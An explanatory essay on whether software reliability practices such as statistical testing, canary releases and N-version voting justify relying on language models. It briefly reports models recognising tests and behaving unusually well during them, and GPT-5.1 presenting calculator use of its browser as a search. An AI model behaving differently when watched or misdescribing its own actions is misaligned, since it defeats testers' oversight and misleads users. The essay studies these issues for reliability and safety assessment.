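# Deploying components whose behavior cannot be fully characterized: software reliability practices and their use with language models

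## What it means for a component's behavior to be uncharacterized

Software reliability engineering is the set of methods engineers use to keep a computer system working acceptably even though some of its parts will sometimes go wrong. Much of it concerns parts that the engineers did not write and do not fully understand. For example, a bank that runs its payment service on Linux relies on an operating system kernel, the central program that controls the hardware and shares it among all other programs. Nobody at the bank, and no single kernel developer, could say how the kernel will respond to every request the bank's software might make. The bank can still justify using it because it runs tests, introduces new versions cautiously, limits the damage a failure can do, and keeps an older version to go back to. In the 2020s, companies also began deploying large language models, programs that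 produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Their abilities come from training on very large amounts of text, not from instructions written by programmers. Whether the bank's practices also justify relying on a language model depends on why the model's behavior is hard to know.

### Terms

A component is a part of a larger system, with its own inputs and outputs, and the system's builders may not have made it. Its specification states what it should do. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. This can happen because the system violates its specification, or because the specification describes the intended function badly, in which case a component can fail while meeting its specification exactly. The second case matters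 little for a kernel but more for a language model, whose instructions are often a few paragraphs of ordinary English.

In software testing, an oracle is a procedure that decides whether an output is acceptable. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) treats an oracle as a partial function D from test sequences (an input, then an observation) to true or false. It is partial because it may give no verdict on some cases. The paper compares D with an ideal oracle G, which is always right but almost never available. D is sound if everything it accepts is correct (D(a) implies G(a)), and complete if it accepts everything that is correct (G(a) implies D(a)). Suppose a program must return a customer's address in the data format JSON. A check for valid JSON is complete but unsound, because it accepts a wrong address if the JSON is valid. A letter-by-letter comparison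 with a correct stored answer is sound but incomplete, because it rejects "St." where the stored answer has "Street".

A regression is a change that makes something worse than in the previous version. According to Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on bringing new versions into service, new program versions and new settings trigger most of the company's incidents. A tester looking for regressions can use the old version as an oracle for the new one, first comparing the two and then judging correctness only where they differ.

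A component's behavior is characterized when engineers know it well enough to predict, for every input in the intended use, whether the output will be acceptable. They don't need to predict the exact output. For example, a program that shuffles a deck of cards can be fully characterized even though nobody knows which order will come out. Because the term describes engineers' knowledge rather than the component's quality, a component may work flawlessly for years and still be uncharacterized if nobody could have predicted that it would.

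### Why behavior stays uncharacterized

A component's behavior can be uncharacterized for four reasons: there may be too many inputs to test, the behavior may depend on timing or hardware, nobody may have written down what correct output is, and the behavior may depend on who is using or testing the component. It helps to distinguish these reasons because different practices address different ones.

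The Linux kernel has an enormous number of possible configurations, even before counting the data it might receive. *Linux Kernel Configurations at Scale* (Borges, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) reports that it has over 15,000 interdependent configuration options. If just 300 of them were independent yes-or-no choices, they would allow 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, different kernels. The paper's dataset contains 243,232 randomly chosen configurations from seven kernel versions. A simple linear model used to predict the size of the compiled file from the options was off by 88% on average for one version, even though file size is one of the simplest properties of a program. Even listing the options takes guesswork. The operating-system tuning tool described in *Wayfinder* (2026) finds Linux's runtime settings by starting a machine and reading the current value of each writable settings file. It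 assumes that a 0 or a 1 means a yes-or-no option.

Engineers can characterize a component very well even when it has too many inputs to test individually. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, but engineers can reason from its design to all of them at once. Characterization becomes difficult when the inputs are many and engineers cannot infer from the tested ones how the component will handle the rest. Language models are an extreme case. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10^100 possible inputs of just twenty tokens. Most are gibberish, but no rule identifies the ones users will send, and engineers cannot yet predict from the model's parameters how it will respond to them. They can test a sample of the inputs, but sampling has limits, which become severe when the failures of interest are rare.

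Timing can also make a program behave differently on an input that has already been tested. A data race occurs when two threads, sequences of instructions that run side by side, access the same piece of memory at the same moment and at least one of them writes to it. To trigger one, a tester needs both an input that brings the two threads to that memory and an unlucky order of execution. *Concurrency Testing in the Linux Kernel via eBPF* (2025) notes that the number of possible orders grows exponentially with the number of instructions. Two threads of twenty steps each can interleave in about 138 billion ways. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Coupling*, built a tool that first looks for promising inputs and then forces particular orders on them. It found 187 data races in eight modules of Linux 6.17, a mature and very widely used program, and the researchers judged 59 of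 them harmful. The result is consistent with what Avižienis and colleagues wrote in 2004, that most faults remaining in large software are "elusive", with triggers that depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests.

Language models vary from run to run too, partly by design, since the software that runs them usually picks each next token at random from the likely ones. Turning that randomness off does not always remove the variation. Computers round their arithmetic, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, in the usual number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Hardware may add in a different order when it groups requests differently under heavy load. When two tokens are nearly tied, a small rounding difference can change which one is picked, and the model then generates the rest of the text from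 a different starting point.

Language models are not the only components that lack a specification. Barr and colleagues observe that most testers in industry work without formal specifications and check results by hand. Still, somebody could write down the expected result for most of what a kernel does. A program that saves ten bytes to a file and reads them back should get the same ten bytes, and a crash is a failure whether or not a document says so. This is harder when a language model summarizes a forty-page lease for a tenant, because thousands of different summaries would do. Whether leaving out the subletting clause is a failure depends on the tenant's plans, and two careful lawyers might disagree about it. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) points out that companies offering models over the internet supply no specification of behavior to test against. It proposes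 that the customer write one, with measurable rules such as valid JSON in every case or a pass rate above 95% on generated database code. Such rules help where they apply, and some tasks have excellent oracles, such as a program that checks mathematical proofs. The lease summary has none, so a missing specification is a reason to call a model's behavior uncharacterized in some uses but not in others.

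A component's behavior can also depend on who is using it. A kernel treats users differently according to written rules, such as refusing a file to someone without permission. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, looked for cases where language models treat users differently without a rule that calls for it. They placed conversations that 1,396 people had held with language models before questions whose answers should not depend on the asker, such as whether a symptom needs medical attention. They measured how two openly available models, Llama3 and Qwen3, divided their probability between "yes" and "no". In some applications the responses differed significantly between Black and white users, or between women and men, on more than half of the questions.

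The figure should be read with caution because a significant difference may be a small shift in probability that doesn't change the answer, and because Kearney and colleagues deliberately chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was most uncertain. Whole conversations also preceded the questions, so the topics people had raised may have affected the answers along with their way of writing. A separate experiment in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) avoids this last problem by asking the same factual questions under different stated identities. The accuracy of Llama 3.3's answers varied with the identity, while measurements of the model's internal states suggested that its underlying knowledge stayed about the same. A tester who asks every question as the same kind of user will miss this sort of variation.

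Language models can often tell when a user is testing them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and each company's newest closed model scored higher than its older ones. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports the same ability in experiments on 37 open models.

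The evidence is mixed on whether language models act differently when they recognize a test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* quotes the developer's own report that this model, after recognizing a test, "would generally behave unusually well". *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, which found that when reasoning models stated that they were in a test, it had little effect on what they did. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation. Engineers assume that a kernel behaves in tests much as it does elsewhere, but they cannot assume this of a language model, even if it is perhaps true of most. Ordinary software can also cheat on a test, as Volkswagen's diesel engines did on emissions tests,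 but somebody had to program that deception. A language model can learn in training to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it.

### The parts of a language model product

A product that uses a language model has several parts, though people often call the whole thing "the model". Training produces the weights, a very large set of numbers. When a user types a question, software combines it with standing instructions and any earlier conversation, splits the text into tokens, and uses the weights to compute a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it, and repeats the computation until the answer is finished. If the output is a request to use a tool, such as a search engine, other software runs the tool and adds the result to the input. A language model that acts through tools in this way is called an agent.

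| Part | What it does | Who usually controls it in a hosted product |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Turn input text into probabilities for the next token | Provider |
| Serving stack | Runs the weights: hardware, compilers, numerical routines, sampling code, request routing | Provider |
| Reasoning-effort setting | Governs how much the model works through a problem before it answers | Deployer, among the levels on offer |
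| System prompt | Gives standing instructions ahead of the user's text | Deployer |
| Tools | Let the model search, run code, edit files or make payments | Deployer, and whoever runs the tool |
| Memory | Puts earlier conversation or stored notes back into the input | Deployer; its content grows with use |

Each row can change while the others stay fixed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes three changes to the company's coding product within two months, to the effort setting, the retained reasoning and the system prompt. Each lowered quality, though the underlying service did not change. One product name can also cover more than one set of weights. When a safety filter flags a cybersecurity or biology request to Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026, the older Opus 4.8 answers it, so a test of Fable 5 that triggers the filter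 is partly a test of Opus 4.8. According to early Anthropic figures quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of sessions involve no such substitution.

### Provider and deployer

The provider is the company that trains and serves a model, and the deployer is the organization that builds a product on it. One company can be both, as Anthropic is with its coding product. When they are separate, each lacks information the other has. The provider holds the weights and runs the serving stack, so it can compare versions directly and inspect the model's computation. But it usually cannot tell whether an answer was right for the deployer's purpose, such as whether an invoice total was correct or a summary omitted an important clause. The deployer can find that out and controls the prompt and tools, but it can observe only the model's answers.

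Chishti and colleagues stress that a model's weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure can all change while its internet address stays the same. Providers rarely expose version identifiers detailed enough to reveal these changes. In their trial, a database function that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote passed all its tests one day and failed one the next, which they took to suggest an unannounced change of infrastructure. But they ran each prompt only three to five times, so ordinary randomness would explain the result about as well. Deployers face the same problem, because the two causes look alike from outside.

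A provider can also lower performance on purpose. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 launched with a safeguard that limited its effectiveness on certain requests without telling the user, and that Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The safeguard targeted requests for help developing frontier language models, according to a passage reproduced in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard in its documentation, but a deployer whose requests were affected would have seen only worse answers, with nothing to distinguish them from the model's ordinary mistakes. After criticism, Anthropic said it would make the safeguard visible.

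Deployers can partly check which model a host is serving. In *Forty Questions* (2026), a scorer identified ten out of ten disguised models on a hosting service from their one-word answers to about 95 questions, and eight out of ten from the best twenty questions. This method would expose a host that sold one model under another's name, but it would not reliably detect a slightly altered version of the right model. In a further trial, a system prompt that gave the model a made-up persona cut the rate of correct identification by 9 to 16 percentage points. A deployer that needs more certainty can run a model with downloadable weights on its own machines, which gives it control over how the model is served but also the work of managing it.

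### Asking after the premises

Engineers have developed several practices for using uncharacterized components. Statistical testing estimates how often a component fails from a sample of its runs. A canary release deploys a change to a small part of the live service before the rest, and regression testing compares a new version with the old. Fault isolation prevents one component's failure from damaging the parts around it. A safety kernel is a small, separately verified part through which every dangerous action must pass, and rollback returns a service to an earlier version known to work.

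Each of these practices works because certain premises hold, so a good record with kernels is not by itself a reason to expect one with language models. For example, a regression test on a fixed set of tasks protects users only if an oracle can tell better output from worse, the difference between versions is distinguishable from the variation between runs, the version tested is the one users later get, and the component behaves in the test as it does in use. With a kernel update, engineers can generally ensure the last two conditions by installing the same file on the test and live machines. With a hosted language model, they need a separate argument or measurement for each of the four.

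Deciding whether a reliability practice suits a language model requires identifying the practice's premises and checking whether each one holds for the model. Some failed premises can be worked around. Repeated runs can average out randomness, and a deployer that hosts its own model can freeze the weights. A missing oracle, or way to tell whether an output is correct, is harder to work around because more runs only produce more answers that nobody can grade.

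## What testing and redundancy can prove about rare failures

Engineers can test a component statistically without knowing how it works. They draw random inputs of the kind the component will receive in service, run it on each one and count the failures. A few hundred runs are enough to reveal frequent failures. A component that passes every test is harder to judge, because it may be perfect or may fail too rarely for the tests to have caught a failure.

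### What a clean record proves

Suppose a component fails on a randomly drawn input with probability p, and no trial influences another. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is approximately −p when p is small. If the true failure probability were above 3/n, n trials would all succeed less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call 3/n a 95% upper limit. For 99% confidence, the limit is 4.6/n. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates the number of trials needed at both confidence levels. A claim of less than one failure in 10,000 demands requires 30,000 trials without a failure at 95% confidence and 46,000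 at 99%.

The limit is an upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. After 3,000 clean trials the limit is one in 1,000, but a component that fails once in 10,000 runs would pass the same test 74% of the time, and a perfect one would always pass. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n. If engineers then repair the fault, they may introduce a new one, about which the earlier record contains no information. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood (2000) considers this risk the most serious difficulty for safety-critical software. The cautious course is to treat the repaired program as a new one and restart the count of trials from zero.

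The designers of Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, originally wanted its software-based protection system to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. According to Littlewood, the experts who weighed the evidence, which included intensive but unrepresentative tests, would accept only a claim of one in 1,000. That proved to be enough after engineers re-examined the safety case for the whole plant. Engineers later ran a test on the scale of 46,000 demands.

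Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that a system that has run for t hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. One way to derive this is to start by treating every failure rate λ as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, each rate has a weight proportional to e^(−λt). Averaging the chance of surviving s more hours, e^(−λs), over those weights gives t/(t + s), which is one half when s equals t. For a period ten times as long as the test, the chance is one in eleven. Someone with good prior reasons to trust the system could claim a higher chance, but the extra confidence would come from those reasons and not from the test.

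### Life-critical software and the exception for slow systems

Some systems need failure rates far below anything on this scale. Littlewood cites a requirement of 10^-9 failures per hour for the flight controls of civil aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long a test of such a system would take. They assumed a failure probability of 10^-9 for a ten-hour mission. The mean time to failure is then 10 / −ln(1 − 10^-9), or about 10^10 hours, which is more than a million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait for the first failure is still 114 years. One failure gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate, and showing with 95% confidence that the system meets the target would take three times as much running without a failure.

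Tracking a program's improvement as programmers remove bugs doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli took data on a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six bugs, and assumed the trend would continue. The program would then need 23 repairs to reach the target, and the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear.

They did find an exception for systems that receive few inputs. If a system receives K inputs per hour in service and a test takes R hours per input, the expected test time for a mission of t hours with failure probability P is about R × K × t / P. With fewer inputs per mission, each input can have a higher failure probability for the same P, and a fast test can cover years of service in a short time. The results below assume P = 10^-9, a ten-hour mission and a tenth of a second per input.

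| Inputs in service | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

Butler and Finelli thought the exception was of little use for their purposes, because a flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and someone has to check whether each answer is correct.

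Language models are easier to test in parallel than flight computers, since a provider can run many copies at once. Suppose it runs 10,000 requests in parallel and each takes ten seconds. It would finish three million trials in 50 minutes, and if none fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is one in a million. Three billion trials, enough for a limit of one in a billion, would take about 35 days, which would be expensive but feasible for a large company.

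On some tasks, researchers have run tests on this scale. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) evaluates models on school mathematics problems generated from templates, where a program can check the answer. Five nines means 99.999% reliability, or fewer than one failure in 100,000. With an evaluation size of one million, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.0254% of the problems from one template, compared with 0.0614% for a Qwen model built for mathematics. Some combinations of model and template produced no failures. For those, the paper gives an upper limit of 5.3 × 10^-6 on the failure rate, which is higher than 3/n because it matches a stricter, two-sided 99% interval. This is still below one in 100,000, so these models demonstrated five nines on those templates.

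Such a result depends on the automatic checker, because a person who needed two minutes per answer would take 100,000 hours, or about fifty working years, to grade three million answers. A checker that is faster but less reliable than a person weakens the result. If it catches only a share s of the failures, a clean record limits only the rate of failures it would have caught, and the upper limit on the rate of all failures rises to 3/(s × n). A checker that misses half of the failures doubles the limit, which more trials can make up for. But if it misses every failure of a certain kind, s is zero for that kind, and no number of trials can limit the rate of those failures.

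How low a component's failure rate must be also depends on how widely people use it. Littlewood reproduces Adams's 1984 figures on faults in IBM products. About a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. A company with one machine could ignore such a fault, but across 100,000 machines it would cause about twenty failures a year. Language models answer billions of requests a day, so a failure rate of one in a million would still mean thousands of failures daily.

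### When past use counts as evidence

Ladkin and Littlewood argue that years of operation without a relevant failure usually cannot be treated as a test of a component's reliability, because the 3/n rule works only under conditions that operating logs don't establish. They describe a client who wants to use an operating system in a safety-critical product and has logs showing about 10^8 hours without a relevant failure. If the conditions held, the rule would give an upper limit of three failures per 100 million hours.

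For past runs to predict future reliability, future inputs must have exactly the same distribution as past ones, and every past failure must have been detected. The component's behavior on one run must not depend on earlier runs, its failure probability must stay constant, and nothing unrecorded may have affected the results. In one example of an unrecorded influence, a developer had assured assessors that its software did not depend on GPS signals, but the software soon stopped working as intended when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

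They insist on an identical distribution because even a rare difference in inputs can make the failure record misleading. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches software into a hidden maintenance mode, in which its normal function fails. If that combination never occurred in the logs but occurs now and then in the new product, the record will be misleading even though the two sets of inputs are otherwise the same. Let δ be the largest gap between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any set of inputs. The new failure probability can exceed the old one by at most δ, which in this example is the probability of the fatal combination. A δ of one in 10,000 is small enough to support a claim of one failure in 100, but far too large to support a claim of one in a million. For the low failure rates that matter in critical software, the two distributions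 must therefore be nearly identical.

Ladkin and Littlewood also require the software to be deterministic, which would rule out most language models. But the 3/n bound doesn't require determinism. If each trial draws an input at random and the model then draws an answer at random, the trials can still be independent with a constant failure probability, as the bound requires.

Their other conditions are harder to meet. Users do not report every failure, and many never notice that a summary left something out, so a provider with few complaints across a billion past conversations may still have had many failures. Independence between trials is easier to get. Ladkin and Littlewood allow engineers to treat everything between two resets as a single input, so a conversation that starts from a blank state can count as one trial. This no longer applies if the product carries notes from one conversation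 to the next. And whenever the provider changes the weights or the serving stack, the old record describes a different component, for the same reason that a repair restarts the count.

### Whether redundancy rescues the number

Hardware engineers build very reliable systems from less reliable parts by duplicating them. If a machine needs only one of its n power supplies, and each fails independently with probability p, it loses power with probability p^n. With three supplies that each fail once in 1,000 missions, the machine loses power once in a billion missions. If redundant programs also failed independently, engineers could test each one enough to estimate its failure probability, then multiply these probabilities to establish a system failure probability too low for any test to demonstrate.

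N-version programming, proposed by Chen and Avižienis, applies this idea to software. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system takes a majority vote on the outputs. A vote among three programs goes wrong only if at least two of them fail on the same input. If each program fails independently with probability p, the chance of this is 3p² − 2p³, or about 3p² when p is small. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each program runs once a second and fails once in a million runs. With independent failures, the system's probability of failing in an hour is about 10^-8. They point out that without independence, that probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

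Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, and ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs. The average version failed on 0.07% of them. Versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level.

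Programmers who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake. Littlewood also gives a less obvious reason why separately written versions fail together, which goes back to Eckhardt and Lee (1985). Some inputs are harder than others, and one version's failure is evidence that the input is hard, which makes the other version more likely to fail too. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. Even if two versions fail independently on each particular input, the probability that both fail on a random input is the average of θ², which equals the square of the average of θ plus the variance of θ. For example, suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that a tenth of all versions fail on each hard input, and that none fails on the rest. The average failure probability is then one in 1,000. Squaring it predicts one double failure in a million inputs, but the true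 rate is one in 10,000, a hundred times higher.

Showing that a particular set of programs fails independently is no easier than testing the whole system. When three programs vote by majority, the system fails whenever two of them fail together. Double failures must therefore be very rare in a very reliable system, and testing for independence means measuring how often they occur. Butler and Finelli describe programs that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no double failure. Engineers who took this as proof of independence would calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10^-8 per hour, but the real rate would be over 300 times higher.

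### Shared errors among language models

Coding agents now let companies generate separate versions cheaply. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with these agents, using the original specification. They combined 23 models in five coding tools with three programming languages, for a total of 69 attempts. Forty-eight passed the original study's entrance test of 200 cases, and the researchers ran those versions on a million inputs. At least two versions failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently.

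Most of the shared failures came from one error in geometry. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can contain them when they form a long, flat triangle. The error appeared in all three languages and in programs written by models from several companies. An ambiguous passage about angles in the specification caused some of the other failures.

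Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible trios from the 48 versions and found an average of 131 failures per million inputs, compared with 387 for single versions. About 68% of the trios had no failures. But more than half of the single-version average came from one program that failed 10,469 times, and any two good programs could outvote it. The worst trios failed on 419 inputs. The figures are consistent with 18 of the 48 versions failing on nearly the same 419 inputs. A randomly chosen trio has a 31% chance of including at least two of those 18, close to the 32% of trios that failed. If three programs each failed independently on 419 inputs per million, a majority of them would be wrong on about one input in two million. Voting therefore protects well against one unusually bad program but hardly at all against a shared misunderstanding.

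Models also share mistakes when they answer questions directly. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the three wrong options at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for company and architecture. This makes redundancy less effective, because the models that a deployer would most want to combine are the ones whose errors overlap most.

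Majority voting corrects fewer errors when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Fifteen models with independent errors, each right only 70% of the time, would reach about 95% by majority vote. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a deployer without an answer key cannot tell which one.

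The overlap in errors depends on which models a deployer combines. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one is wrong. On a set of difficult science questions, this share ranged from 0.021 to 0.465 across four example pairs. A deployer with enough graded questions could therefore choose a pair with little overlap. But those questions would reveal only errors common enough to measure, so low overlap on them would not prove that overlap is also low for errors that occur once in a million cases.

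Shared errors also make the oracle less reliable. Because grading by hand is slow, many companies use one language model to judge another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that such judges overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own company or family. In the formula above, s is lowest for the mistakes that both models make.

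Littlewood describes a form of redundancy that avoids most of these objections by pairing a complex primary system with a secondary system simple enough that engineers might prove it perfect. Suppose that the primary fails on one demand in 10,000 and that there is a 1% chance that the secondary has any fault. Suppose also that whether the secondary has a fault is independent of whether the primary fails on a given demand. Then, even if a faulty secondary fails every time the primary does, the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most one in a million. This independence assumption is more plausible than assuming that two complex programs fail independently, because whether the secondary has a fault does not depend on how hard the input is. For a language model, the argument could cover a rule such as a payment limit, but not the quality of a summary, which has no such simple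 check.

### Forecasting behavior too rare to observe

When a language model refuses a dangerous request in a test, the tester records a success, whether the model would have complied once in 100 attempts or once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) captures some of this difference by measuring a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. A tester can estimate this by sampling many answers to the same query. With access to the model's token probabilities, the tester can also calculate the probability of one particular bad answer without waiting for it to appear.

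The forecast concerns the most dangerous queries. The riskiest of 1,000 sampled queries gives an idea of the top 0.1%, but a service that receives 100,000 such queries will receive some from the top 0.001%. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is nearly a straight line at high scores, a + bψ, with b negative. They fit this line to the ten highest test scores. To forecast for n queries, they find the score at which the line gives a share of 1/n and convert it back into a probability.

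In a made-up example, the threshold for the riskiest 1% of queries is an elicitation probability of 10^-6, and for the riskiest 0.1% it is 10^-4. The exponent's magnitude falls from 6 to 4, which is two thirds of its previous value. A straight line in ψ means that it falls by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The forecast for the riskiest query in 100,000 is 10^-1.78, or about 1.7%, even though the tester has seen no probability above roughly one in 10,000.

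Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that the model gives at least one bad answer when it answers every query once. This chance can be high even if each query is very unlikely to produce a bad answer. With 100,000 queries that each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing one, it is 63%.

The researchers tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using two Claude models and the versions of them that had not yet received safety training. When they used 900 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, 72% were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than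 overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The better method's average error was still 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold, so some of its forecasts must have missed by a factor of thousands. These large misses concerned very small probabilities, and the average error in the probabilities themselves stayed below 0.02.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed answer, so they didn't count other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled repeatedly from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword anywhere in each answer. They correctly forecast 75% of the time whether at least one query would have an elicitation probability above one half.

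Butler and Finelli's objection to extrapolation applies here. They saw little reason to expect a reliability model that is accurate at moderate failure rates to stay accurate at extremely low ones, and no feasible experiment could check it there. Jones and colleagues checked their extrapolation, but only on deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test. They think it would extend to billions of queries, which is plausible if the trend stays linear, but their forecasts would be badly wrong if it curved. They also assume that test and live queries come from the same distribution, and they did not study what happens when this is false. The assumption is weakest for the kind of use the study covers, because people who want dangerous information change their wording after a refusal.

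### The 2026 work on tail risks

Estimating elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling takes a lot of computation. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduced this with importance sampling in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They altered a model's internal activations so that it gave harmful answers more often, sampled from this unsafe version, and corrected for the alteration. If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer with probability 1% and the original gives it with probability 10^-6, each appearance counts as 1/10,000 of a harmful answer. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires the model's weights, so it is available to a provider but not to a deployer using a hosted model.

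Their experiments also show that a single answer proves little. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When the model was randomly sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a tester who measures one wording accurately may learn little about how the model will respond to the same request in other words.

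Angell and colleagues then used some of the reworded requests to predict the worst case among the others, and the predictions were good. But they had divided the rewordings at random, so both groups contained versions of the same 309 requests. This made the test about as favorable as possible to the shared-distribution assumption. They also acknowledge that the language model they used to judge harm makes mistakes.

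Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare behavior using only a model's answers. Their method breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, to estimate how often a model produces an extremely long answer, they take the longest tenth of its answers, try prompts similar to those that produced them to find still longer answers, take the longest tenth of those, and so on. Five such steps reach a probability of one in 100,000. The method can reach severe cases with as few as 200 evaluations. However, the prompts come from a mathematical construction that turns random points into tokens. Eshra and colleagues say the resulting probabilities are not estimates of how often the behavior will occur in deployment, and they found that the probabilities varied substantially depending on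 how the prompts were generated.

A forecaster must also decide which errors matter most. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring rule for estimates of rare failures because an underestimate can hide a real danger, while an overestimate wastes auditing effort. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead fine-tunes the model to make forecasts of its tail risk more accurate. This might make extrapolation more trustworthy, but the model may still fail too often.

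OpenAI has tested models on inputs drawn from actual use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes real conversations with earlier models, has the new model answer in their place, and counts the misbehavior. After release, the company compares the predicted rates with those in live traffic. According to *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), the study covered about 1.3 million conversations, the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, and the largest errors were about tenfold. Real conversations also give the model fewer signs that it is being tested.

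These results are impressive for common misbehavior, but AlgeriaTech reports that the method cannot reliably detect anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The simulation also finds only what its graders can recognize. During the period studied, GPT-5.1 began using its browser tool as a calculator while presenting this to users as a search. An automated audit could have caught this before release, but a count of already listed misbehaviors would have missed it.

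### Which limit binds

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's researchers argue that replaying real conversations largely reduces the problem of coverage to two others: running enough simulations and having an audit sensitive enough to find what matters. This is true as long as next month's conversations resemble last month's. The quantities defined above make it possible to compare all three limits. With 95% confidence, after n trials in which an oracle that catches a share s of failures found none,

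live failure probability ≤ 3/(s × n) + δ

where δ is again the gap between the test and live distributions. Suppose a company has run three million clean trials, its oracle catches 80% of failures, and one live request in 1,000 is of a kind that the tests never included. The first term is about 1.3 in a million. The second is 1,000 in a million, if every unfamiliar request fails. That is too pessimistic, but even if only 1% of them fail, they add ten failures per million, eight times as many as the first term. Running ten times as many tests would lower the total by only about 10%.

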